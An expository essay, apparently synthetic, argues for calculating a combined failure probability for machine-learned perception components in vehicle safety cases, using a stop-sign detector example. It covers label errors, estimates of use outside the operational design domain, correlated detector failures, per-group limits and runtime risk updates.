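The inside failure rate depends on the mix of test images as well as on the component. In Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs, the true accuracy is 90.7% when the two are weighted by their numbers in Germany, about three dogs for every four cats. A tester who used mostly dogs measured 86%, and would have wrongly rejected the product if the supplier had promised 90%. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) similarly argues that autonomous vehicles need probabilities for the conditions within an ODD as well as a list of them. A public dataset is only a proxy until someone has established how it relates to the intended use.

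Wrong labels in the test data can also hide failures. If an image contains a stop sign but is labelled as having none, the testers will not notice when the component misses the sign. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a failure, so they add the share of wrong labels to the measured failure rate. With 0.1% wrong labels and no use outside the ODD, the component must miss fewer than 64 signs instead of fewer than 149. With the same share of wrong labels and q at 0.0005, the permitted measured rate falls to 0.0005, a quarter of the original target.

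This assumption is pessimistic, but images that are hard for people to label also tend to be hard for the component. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) instead starts with a cone detector's measured success rate of 95.66% (2,334 detections and 106 misses). It then adds uncertainty to allow for the unknown quality of the dataset, though someone still has to decide how much to add.

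### Estimates of use outside the ODD

The number in the formula with the weakest support is probably q. An error of 0.0005 in q matters as much as 50 more misses per 100,000 images, so the expert estimates behind it need to be pessimistic.

The supplier would need about 18,400 independent uses, none of them outside the ODD, to show with 99.99% confidence from records alone that q is at most 0.0005. Stop signs on one journey are not independent, because a driver who crosses into France may pass dozens of French signs in a row. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) warns that vehicle data can cluster by route and weather, and that software updates can change the failure rate while the data accumulate.

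With few records, the result also depends on what the assessor assumed beforehand. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with groups of language-model agents, considers a single prior assumption about usage rarely defensible in this case. It uses a range of priors with the same total weight s. If m of M recorded uses fall outside the ODD, this standard method gives an estimate of q between

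m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

Suppose the supplier has 1,000 records, none of them outside the ODD, and sets s to 2. The estimate then ranges from 0 to about 0.002. At 0, the supplier can use the entire target for failures inside the ODD, but at 0.002 none of the target is left for them.

### Whether the detector and the model fail together

Multiplying a model's failure rate by a detector's miss rate gives the rate of undetected failures only if the failures and misses are independent. Suppose the model fails on half of all inputs outside the ODD and the detector misses half of all such inputs. If the errors are independent, a quarter of these inputs lead to undetected failures. If the detector misses exactly the inputs on which the model fails, the share rises to half.

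Setting f_out to 1 removes the need for this assumption, because every input the detector misses then counts as a failure. Inside the ODD, Kläs and colleagues measure the share of actual failures that the component flags, so their 30% already reflects any tendency of the model and the component to fail together.

That detection rate may still change with the conditions. Dario and colleagues' model-scope monitor caught about 20% of errors on unaltered runway images but only about 6% under the strongest noise. If the detection rate in the stop-sign example fell from 30% to 6%, the permitted rate inside the ODD would drop from 0.0025 to about 0.0019. A component the supplier had approved at 0.0024 would then exceed the target, even if it missed no more signs than before.

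### The case for one number

Aviation engineers do not usually assign failure probabilities to software. As Pai explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, they set targets for hardware and rely on a rigorous development process to find and correct errors in software. A trained network with fixed parameters is as deterministic as other software, which could be a reason not to assign it a failure probability either.

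Pai's answer is that the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. The network always gives the same wrong answer to the same image, but the wrong answers have a long-run frequency:

p = Σ Pr(x), summed over the inputs x that the network gets wrong

where Pr(x) is the probability of meeting input x. This lets him include the network in a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of component failures into that of a system failure. That is how he derived his limit of 10% missed images, which a vague requirement such as "high accuracy" would not allow.

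A number also lets a supplier compare different safety measures. In the stop-sign example, checking the car's position raises the permitted failure rate about as much as 20 fewer misses in the test would. A supplier who treats the two as unrelated qualitative arguments can't use this comparison to decide which to improve.

### Objections and a workable compromise

An average failure rate can meet its target even when one group of people bears most of the risk. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that may fail to detect at most one person in 100 million. If it fails to detect light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at 2 × 10⁻⁸, and both groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸. This roughly meets the overall requirement, but the train fails to detect dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people. Wiesbrock therefore requires the limit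 to hold for each group separately.

A failure rate per sign also doesn't measure harm. If 10,000 cars each pass 1,000 stop signs a year, a rate of 0.002 means 20,000 misses. The number that lead to collisions depends on the cross traffic, the speed and whether another sensor or the driver reacts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* notes that safety cases often have to link component failure rates to hazard rates, exposure and severity. Herd and colleagues consider a single statistical model of a whole vehicle usually infeasible. They prefer to estimate components separately, and developers can combine these estimates with qualitative arguments.

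Others object that a failure probability fixed before release soon becomes outdated. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, recalculate the risk while a simulated convoy is driving. A neural network reads German traffic signs, and a statistical test compares the colours in each image with the training data. A Bayesian network combines both results with the vehicles' speed and spacing. If an image differs too much from the training data, the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's parking system similarly updates its estimate as fog or light changes.

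Such estimates help determine when a car should slow down, but they can't replace the calculation before release, because someone has to approve the car before it drives. They also depend on thresholds and probabilities that developers chose in advance. For example, Arshadizadeh and colleagues reject an image if any of its three colour channels has a p-value of 0.01 or less. If the p-values are accurate, this rule alone could reject up to 3% of familiar images.

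In Kläs and colleagues' safety case, the supplier must meet the target and also show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. This means making any further improvement whose cost is proportionate to its benefit. A supplier who has reached 0.0019 would still have to make a cheap fix for frosted signs.

The case for calculating a combined failure probability is convincing, provided that the supplier publishes each zone's contribution along with the total. Each contribution should also have its own limit. Otherwise, the supplier could offset a growing coverage gap by reducing errors on common signs, which are the easiest to collect and test.
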